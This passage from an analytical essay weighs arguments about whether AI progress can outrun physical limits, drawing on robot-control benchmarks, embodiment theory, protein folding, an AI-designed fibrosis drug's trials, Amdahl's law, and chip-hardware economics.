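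The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used the argument against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and she has only some sticks, and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help her.

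Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They therefore conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. When they gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", it could not finish the sum, and they predicted that no model trained purely on text could. That same year, GPT-3, which also learned from text alone, added two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples.

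Bender and Koller could reply that doing sums isn't the same as knowing what numbers mean. A better defence is that the octopus only overheard two islanders chatting, while language models learn from survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks. The people who wrote these had bodies, so the models are in a sense grounded through them. This is probably true, but it concedes a great deal, since a machine that can use human experience in this way doesn't have to go through it itself.

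Current models also train on pictures and on code that computers have run, which Bender and Koller would count as more than form, so the models are a poor test of the claim about meaning. But they learned to write software and prove theorems without first learning to move around a room, which makes them a good test of the strong form of Brooks's hypothesis.

### Language models at the controls

Brooks doubted that large language models would help even with robots. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* reproduces an article by Samuel Greengard in which Brooks says, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

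The results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In September, an OpenAI employee connected the company's new general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control tests, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, those that wrote better code usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

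Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is the most systematic test of general models with a humanoid body. Each model wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each time from those files.

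The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. This pattern is consistent with Moravec's paradox. The abacus task involves more arithmetic than the laundry, but a crumpled shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

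Ten scenes per task give only a rough success rate. The test also runs in a simulator, which contains only the physics its programmers put in, so a good score does not guarantee the same skill with a real hand, whose motors wear and whose grip slips.

Performance also depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared several methods on a real two-armed robot. When Astra chose from a menu of ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easy test. When it used camera images to control the movements, it succeeded in 90% on a harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software.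 Although the broader results count against Brooks, this comparison gives him some support, because the model did better when it could keep looking than when it chose among written labels.

### The robot in the car factory

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its place in a container. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. The reported success rate was 96%, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how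 fast the line was moving.

Without those details, 96% is difficult to interpret. If it refers to whole containers, one in 25 goes wrong. If it refers to single brackets, a container of twenty would come out right only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). The task is also much narrower than the ten in the simulated test, but it is useful as evidence about training. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said a few weeks of extra training brought large gains, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. So the robot needed training for the job, as the weak form of the hypothesis would predict, but the training took only weeks.

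### Touch and the 100,000-year data gap

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks criticized several companies' plans to train humanoids on video of people using their hands. He objected that the video leaves out the most important information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he cited an experiment in which someone whose fingertips had been numbed took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match. He argued that deep learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways of capturing and preparing sound and pictures, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

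The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg had described a related shortage the month before, in the journal *Science Robotics*, as a "100,000-year data gap". The figure comes from comparing a language model's training text with the time a person would need to read it. The arithmetic goes roughly like this:

- A large model trains on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which come to about 11 trillion words.
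- At 240 words a minute, day and night, a person would need about 89,000 years to read them.
- A large collection of robot data holds about 10,000 hours, or a little over one year.

Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would need about 27 years to record 89,000 years of experience, and a million robots would need a little over three months. The data gap therefore exists largely because there are too few robots that people have a reason to use. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to be put to work, where they can gather data.

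The comparison also assumes that an hour of robot data teaches about as much as an hour of reading, and that robots have to start from nothing. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder argues that web text was so valuable because nearly every new page added something novel. By that standard, a few hours of varied work might add far more than a thousand hours of folding the same shirt. He expects robots to learn as language models did, by large-scale imitation followed by trial and error in simulation.

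*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes a walking controller trained entirely in simulation. Thousands of virtual robots with slightly different bodies dealt with trips, slips and shoves, gaining years of experience in a few hours. The controller then worked on real robots without further adjustment. Simulated experience can apparently replace real experience for walking on a floor, but soft cloth and soapy plates are harder to simulate.

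Robots have already done some tasks that seemed to require touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist who designed a set of challenges for humanoids says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, after learning from people who had operated them by remote control hundreds of times. This counts against Brooks's claim about touch, but less clearly against his claim about video of human hands, because the demonstrations recorded what worked for the robots' own arms.

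Robot fingers are still a weak point. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists, by task, the results Google DeepMind reported in July 2026 for Apollo with five-fingered hands. The robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Brooks would expect this difference, since a person starting a bulb in its socket feels for the thread. Robots with simple grippers managed precise insertions in about 90% of trials.

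Progress since then has been fast. By November, Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The earlier model failed every attempt at both. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks using real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the best language model's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. GPT-6.2 Astra also became the first model to unfold a T-shirt in the test, after other models had failed 143 times.

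### The form of the hypothesis that survives

The strong form of Brooks's claim, that intelligence must be built up from a body, has failed. Models learned to reason without bodies, and the general ability they gained then made them better at controlling robot bodies, the reverse of the order Brooks thought necessary. He also counted keeping oneself alive as part of the essence of intelligence, and none of these robots has to do that.

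The weak form holds up better, although the necessary contact with the world is easier to get and less direct than Brooks expected. Some of it comes from people's writing and some from simulators, and a few practice episodes or weeks of training may supply the rest. The leading models also seem to have had more of this contact than their general-purpose label implies. Playground calculates that GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, a gap that multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about nine. Playground suggests that developers have been training their models specifically to use robots. If so, part of the recent jump is evidence for grounding.

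The systems that work best also look a little like Allen. A slow reasoning model sets the goal, and a fast controller, trained on a real or simulated body, keeps the robot upright and moves its hands. Unlike Allen's, their top layer has a detailed picture of the world and makes plans. Brooks wrote in 1990 that the symbolic approach and his own seemed complementary, but he left combining them for another time.

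For the singularity, this means that reasoning can advance without waiting for robots, but progress in physical work still requires paying for failed attempts. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's index, the best language model fully succeeds about one time in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of which goes to failed attempts. Playground projects that if the pace since September holds for another year, the success rate will reach nine in ten and the cost will fall to about $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish only about a quarter of the tasks. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the cost falls even in the slower projection, and Brooks's argument depends on it staying high.

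## Protein folding and new medicines: what thinking can do without experiments

A robotics company loses a few minutes when a robot fails to load a dishwasher, but a failed drug can set its makers back ten years. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, centres his case against the singularity on delays of this kind. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he accused believers in the singularity of "a confusion between intelligence and work".

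### What Kelly said thinking cannot do

Kelly quotes a scenario for the first days after a machine surpasses humans:

1. Within hours, the machine takes over the unused computing power on the internet.
2. In a few more hours, it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, so it can work out what shape any protein it designs will take.
3. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make proteins.
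4. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier. When someone mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny device controlled by sound, which builds more advanced devices.

Kelly imagined such a machine appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that not much would happen the next day. Nobody knows how cells age, and the existing literature doesn't contain the answer, so even a machine that understood all of it would need experiments to find out. Experiments on living things take "years, or months, or at least days", and intelligence does not speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

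Kelly thinks machines will probably surpass humans, quite possibly before 2045, and that they will speed up science. So although he calls the singularity an illusion, his argument supports only a slower one. How much slower depends on where experiments fall within the range of durations he gives. A laboratory that gets a result every day can learn from 365 experiments in a row each year, while one that follows patients for a decade learns from only one experiment in ten years.

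In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he added that intelligence is only one factor in progress, alongside data, experiments and trial and error, both in medicine and in the design of better minds. He also argued that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body, and checking a simplified one against real bodies takes as long as the processes in those bodies. Protein folding, which he had listed among the fantasies, has since become the best test of both claims.

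### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For half a century biologists hoped to calculate the shape from the sequence of the chain. In a blind contest in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. By 2022 the company had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins. Other researchers have used AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. The second step of Kelly's scenario has therefore more or less happened, and it did not require a machine smarter than people.

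AlphaFold depended on a great many experiments. It trained on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven. To determine most of these structures, researchers had to purify a protein, get it to form a crystal, fire X-rays at it and work backwards from the resulting pattern. A common estimate is $100,000 per structure, which puts the cost of producing the training set at about $17 billion. The final training run took about eleven days on 128 processor cores.

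AlphaFold also drew on the results of evolution, a series of experiments that nobody designed. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species. Natural selection removed the combinations that didn't work, so if two distant positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch when the protein folds.

These facts support Kelly's claim that intelligence is only one factor. But the experimental results were already in the archive, and $17 billion spread over 200 million predictions comes to about $85 each. Physical work slows progress much less when people can do it once and reuse the results without limit than when they have to repeat it every time.

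Kelly's point about simulations is correct but matters less than he thought. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. Even so, a prediction takes minutes, while many proteins fold in under a second. But to be useful, AlphaFold only had to be faster than crystallographers, who can spend months or years on one structure.

AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a single still shape, although many proteins change shape as they work, and about a third of the human protein sequence has no fixed shape. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and its makers did not design it to predict how a single mutation changes a protein's stability. AlphaFold 3 added drug-like molecules and DNA in 2024, but it too mostly predicts still structures. These predictions don't show whether blocking a given protein will help a patient.

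### How much a reasoner can infer from little data

Kelly assumes that the answers are not already hidden in the data people have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, attacked that assumption in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern visible only from Earth, at one bit per second. They stop after about a month and a half and some four million bits, and the next message comes ten years later. By then two theories of the first message have survived. It was either a picture of a world with five dimensions of space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. The second message fits only the five-dimensional world. Physicists use the third to correct their equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky concludes that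 a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

There is sound mathematics behind this. On average, one bit of evidence can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits could pick out one theory from about a million (2²⁰). A webcam frame contains millions of bits, so the sheer quantity of data is seldom the limit. What matters is whether the data bear on the question. The rule for comparing theories A and B is:

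new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same frames, the fraction equals 1, and a million more frames do not change the odds. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he says that you learn nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it.

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that apples falling in front of a webcam are in this position. Newton's theory says that two apples attract each other, but a pair of 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure such a force. The video is also consistent with the ground simply pulling on everything, or with the camera being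 aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the essay are computer graphics, made with code that doesn't include general relativity.

The two writers disagree less than it seems, because a person can think of a theory without experiments but usually needs them to find out whether it is true. Einstein reached general relativity with very little new data. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses Einstein's case to argue that current language models cannot make such a leap, which would be a limit on those models and not on thought in general.

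Yudkowsky's argument also depends on physics being simple. A reasoner can favour the simplest theory that fits the data, and in physics this has worked very well. But human metabolism is the product of billions of years of accidents, so the simplest account that fits the data is probably wrong.

At the end of the story, the humans solve the aliens' version of protein folding and trick an alien into mixing some vials that arrive by post, much as in the scenario Kelly criticized. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, so an hour of alien laboratory work lasts about seven million years for the humans, most of whom spend it frozen. They can wait because nothing threatens them in the meantime, but thinking faster does not make the vials react any sooner.

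### Following one drug: rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. One program ranked possible targets using measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, starting from crystal structures that other scientists had published.

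Chemists then made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved and liver extracts broke them down too fast, so the team had to improve them. The "thinking" stage therefore included a good deal of laboratory work. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* attributes part of the success to the fact that TNIK keeps one dominant shape. AlphaFold also handles proteins of this kind best.

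This stage took about 18 months, compared with an industry norm of three to five years according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* puts its reported cost at about $150,000. After that, "you're moving with the speed of traffic", Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), which also gives the company's schedule.

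| Stage | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI identifies the target | End of 2019 | None |
| Company chooses the molecule | About 18 months later | None |
| Phase I: is it safe? | Began about 30 months into the project | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial |
| Phase IIa: early signs in patients | June 2023 to August 2024 | 71 patients |
| Phase III: does it work? | First dose by September 2026 | 320 patients planned |
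| Phase III results | December 2029, expected | |
| Approval | September 2030, hoped for | |

The phase IIa trial compared three doses with a placebo over 12 weeks at 22 sites in China. Doctors measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, reports that the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). Specialists regard a change of about 80 millilitres as enough to matter to a patient.

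That is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The two averages differ by 119 millilitres, with a combined margin of error of roughly 125 either way, so the result is still just compatible with the drug having no effect. One placebo patient's two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres, and an error of that size shifts the average of a group of 17 by about 35. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from the hospital that led the trial, reports diarrhoea in about one patient in seven and liver abnormalities in as many, all of which cleared up when treatment stopped.

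The history of this disease gives reason for caution. A drug called ziritaxestat also did well in a small 12-week trial. Its makers then ran two large phase III trials and stopped both early, because the drug did not work and more patients had died on it than on placebo. No one had predicted this from what was known beforehand, which is strong evidence for Kelly's argument.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in rentosertib's phase III trial on 9 September. Nerandomilast, a conventional drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), has already completed phase III. According to AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025), the trial had 1,177 patients, and the higher dose reduced loss of lung capacity by 68.8 millilitres. The Pulmonary Fibrosis Foundation's *Clinical Trials Blog* (2025) reports that US regulators approved the drug in October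 2025, the first new treatment for the disease in over a decade.

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers relied on physics simulation as well as machine learning.

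### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If a fraction p of the job can go s times faster and the rest cannot change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug takes ten years, three for design and seven for trials that nobody can shorten. Then p is 0.3. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need seven years to deliver the drug. The table also shows the effect of shortening the trials.

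| Design | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 0.3 years | 7 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Instant | 7 years | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Instant | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.86 |
| 3 years | 1 year | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Instant | 1 year | 1 year | 10 |

Thinking ten times faster saves most of the time that faster thinking can save, and infinitely fast thinking saves less than four months more. Cutting the trials to a year, without speeding up the designers, saves much more time than infinitely fast thinking.

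Faster thinking gives a smaller speedup with Rentosertib's real figures than in the example. The drug's schedule runs for about 10.75 years, including 1.5 years for design. If design had taken 4 years, the middle of the usual range, the total would have been about 13.25 years. AI has therefore made the drug's development as a whole about 1.2 times faster.

Amdahl's law limits how fast one drug can be developed, though, and doesn't limit how many can be developed at once. If AI designed a thousand good candidates this year, and there were enough hospitals and patients to test them, they could all become available at about the same time. The law is most restrictive when one discovery has to wait for the result of another.

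### Making the experiments faster

Kelly treats the pace of experiments as fixed. The futurist Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, make them smaller, run more of them at once and choose better ones. He cites a robot that tests 1,536 compounds simultaneously, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

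Anissimov also thinks people need less data than they suppose. The ancients had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon and apparently never did. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which contains about 168 bits. They could do this only because they had seen Napoleon before. Like AlphaFold, they relied on a large store of earlier examples, which may not exist for a disease nobody understands.

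The point about running experiments in parallel has held up well. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells, which avoids waiting for cells to grow. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. In six rounds the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures, which would have taken nearly a century at one test a day, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

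Automation can also produce wrong answers quickly. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, and other chemists argued from the same data that none of them was new.

Better choices might matter even more than speed. AIAIAI.FYI gives the usual pass rates as about 70% for phase I, 33% for phase II and 25% to 30% for phase III. At those rates, about one drug in sixteen gets through all three. If AI could raise each rate to 80%, about one in two would. Each trial would take just as long, but developers would need about an eighth as many attempts per success. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do this for phases II and III, and rentosertib will provide only one data point.

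Anissimov goes too far when he concludes that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds, because a trial that follows patients' lungs for a year still takes a year, however fast the superintelligence thinks.

### Amodei's century in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts this kind of limit but still expects medicine to change enormously. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI, which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. In biology, the scarce things include good data and time, because cells grow and people age slowly.

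Amodei nevertheless thinks the returns to intelligence are high, because a few new tools drive most of the progress. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of it. The same few scientists often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also often come later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

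The CRISPR example is strong evidence that better thinking would have helped, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Nobody keeps a list of the equally promising ideas from the 1980s that would have failed, and someone would have had to test those too. Amodei allows for some of this. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in one year, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of improvement and each round takes time.

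His case also depends on faster trials. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, which statistics bears out. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 × (spread between patients ÷ size of the effect)²

In rentosertib's phase IIa trial, the standard deviation of patients' results was around 180 millilitres. With that much spread, reliably detecting a difference of 119 millilitres would take about 37 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had. Detecting half that difference would take about 146 per group, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested with a quarter of the patients.

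The phase III schedule shows how much time this could save. The company allows 48 months from the first dose to approval. Recruitment takes 26 of them, at a rate of about one patient per site every four months. Treating the last patient takes 12, and analysis, paperwork and official review take the other 10. Only the 12 months of treatment are calendar time in Kelly's sense. The rest depends on money, hospitals, rules and willing patients, all of which AI might help with but can't supply by thinking alone.

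Amodei points out that COVID vaccines won approval in nine months, and thinks a typical drug could take about a year from start to finish. The vaccines had two unusual advantages: governments paid in advance, and the virus was infecting so many people that the trials produced results quickly. A drug for a slow disease has neither advantage. But even two or three years per drug would be a major change. A decade is not quite long enough for one complete attempt on rentosertib's schedule, but it would be enough for three attempts at three years each, or ten at one year each, with each attempt building on the last.

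Ageing is the hardest case for Amodei, as he recognises, because directly testing whether a drug lengthens life takes decades. Researchers would need a substitute, such as a blood test that predicts lifespan, or an animal or simulated model that responds as people do. Insilico already uses "ageing clocks" of this kind to choose its targets. Researchers could reuse a good substitute many times, as they do the Protein Data Bank, but they would first have to check it against people's actual lifespans.

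## Computer chips: the argument that computation is physical

Kelly's objection is about experiments and sets no limit on how fast or cheaply a machine could think. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues that thinking is running into limits too. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), published on 10 December, he says that theorists of superintelligence treat computing as an abstract idea, as philosophers do in thought experiments, and forget that "computation is physical". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do everything a person can, which for Dettmers includes physical work.

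Dettmers made his name by finding ways to store AI models in fewer bits. His argument has four steps:

1. Useful computing means moving data as well as calculating with it, and moving it is the harder part.
2. Since about 2018, chip designers have relied on improvements that each work only once, and these have nearly run out.
3. Each equal step of progress in AI takes several times the resources of the step before.
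4. Better chips used to cover that rising cost. Now that they have stopped improving, useful scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

He concludes that a superintelligence could fill gaps in what people can already do but could not start a runaway process, because it would face the same rising costs as everyone else.

### Moving data and calculating with it

A processor keeps the numbers it will need soon in small stores called caches. The L1 cache sits beside the arithmetic circuits and responds fastest. The L2 and L3 caches hold more but respond more slowly. All three use the same technology, so Dettmers attributes the difference in speed to distance.

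He says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a wire without amplifiers. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge needed to fill it, so a signal takes four times as long. Engineers can add amplifiers along the wire so that doubling its length only doubles the delay, but the amplifiers use energy and take up space.

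The energy figures support Dettmers more clearly. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one from main memory took about 640. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for multiplying much more than the energy needed for fetching. Dettmers says memory now fills almost all of a chip's area, and that a manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but they would sit idle until data arrived.

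A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, every time it produces another token. According to *AI Hardware Economics* (2026), Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read about 20 terabytes a second. Reading the whole memory once takes about 15 milliseconds. If a model fills the memory and produces one token per reading, no user can get more than about 70 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. An operator can shorten the reading time by splitting the model between several chips that read their shares at the same time, but then the chips have to exchange data with each other.

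The operator can also use the reading time better by serving many people at once. According to *token economics* (2026), a data-centre chip can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one weight. Serving one user takes only about one multiplication per weight, so a chip with a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and keeping it busy takes about 300 users. If a model uses only an eighth of its weights for each token, as some do, the number of users needed rises to 2,400. Dettmers is therefore right that large models are much cheaper to run for a company with a huge number of customers.

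The same ratio counts against his claim that memory keeps getting relatively more expensive. It has stayed near 300 from Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip to Rubin, so memory speed has roughly kept up with arithmetic speed over that period.

### Improvements that work only once

Dettmers claims that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. He attributes later gains to a series of added features, including special circuits for multiplying grids of numbers, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and lower numerical precision.

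Numerical precision is the clearest example of why Dettmers calls these gains one-off. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16, yet neural networks still work surprisingly well with numbers this coarse. Each time designers halve the number of bits, the chip has half as much data to move and can do roughly twice as many operations. Going from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 gives three doublings. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, and Dettmers thinks 4 bits is already about the best compromise.

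The date of 2018 is harder to defend. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, could do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and cost around $10,000. The B200, announced in 2024, does about 2,250 trillion at the same precision and costs perhaps $35,000. That is 18 times the speed for 3.5 times the price, or about five times as much computing per dollar. Memory speed per dollar grew only about 2.5-fold, as Dettmers would expect. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing, doubling about every three years, though much more slowly than on Kurzweil's price curve.

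His criticism of exaggerated claims is better supported. *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) examines a thirtyfold improvement that marketing material advertised for a new generation of AI chips. Without a one-time accounting trick, the figure falls to about eighteenfold, and Anderson puts the real hardware improvement at 47%. The title refers to the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Designers who want a bigger chip have to join separate pieces of silicon, as Nvidia did with the B200, so part of the apparent improvement comes from using more silicon. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* similarly reports that, across the industry, the trend of twice as many transistors for the same price every two years has already stalled by some measures and is approaching physical limits by others.

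Chips could still get cheaper after reaching their physical limits. *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to a 2015 essay by Dettmers, points out that a technology's cost can keep falling after the technology stops improving, as manufacturers gain experience and expand. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue after paying for production, so strong competition could in principle make its chips several times cheaper without any change to the chips themselves, though this would be a one-time gain.

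### Exponential resources for linear progress

Dettmers's third step, that linear improvement needs exponential resources, has good support in AI. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on the compute used to train it. They found roughly:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. Reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase in compute, and halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute.

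He gives two reasons why this should hold far beyond AI. Resources take up space, so gathering more of them in one place gets harder. Ideas within a field also overlap, so most new ones refine old ones and add little. His main example is physics, where individuals once made great discoveries, but colliders now cost billions and mostly rule out theories.

How bad this is for AI depends on the measure. An 11% cut in loss sounds small, but a few such cuts may be enough to take a model from failing at a kind of task to doing it reliably, which matters more to its users than the loss itself. Progress that is linear on one measure can be explosive on another, and Dettmers does not show that his measure is the one that matters for an AI doing research.

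His account of the past is also doubtful. He says that exponentially better GPUs used to cancel out the exponential need for resources, so developers paid roughly linear costs. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so developers were already paying exponentially more while chips were improving. If chips improve more slowly, developers will have to find money faster than before, but exponentially rising costs will not be a new problem.

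### Fu's reply about unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads research on kernels (the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip) at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models in service often use less than 10%. He expects better software, designed together with the hardware, to recover much of the rest, and training in 4-bit numbers to bring further gains. He adds that models lag behind hardware. Those in use in December 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to produce a model.

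At 20% utilisation, perfect software would give a fivefold gain in training, and reaching 50% would give a 2.5-fold gain. Either gain would be large, but it too could happen only once. Some of it may also be out of reach, because chips often sit idle for the reason Dettmers gives, that they are waiting for data. Better software can help by having the chip use each number more times before discarding it, but it can't shorten the wires that carry the data.

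Fu's point about the lag is more damaging to the forecast. If companies have already bought chips that no finished model has used, AI can keep improving for a year or two even if chip design stops advancing.

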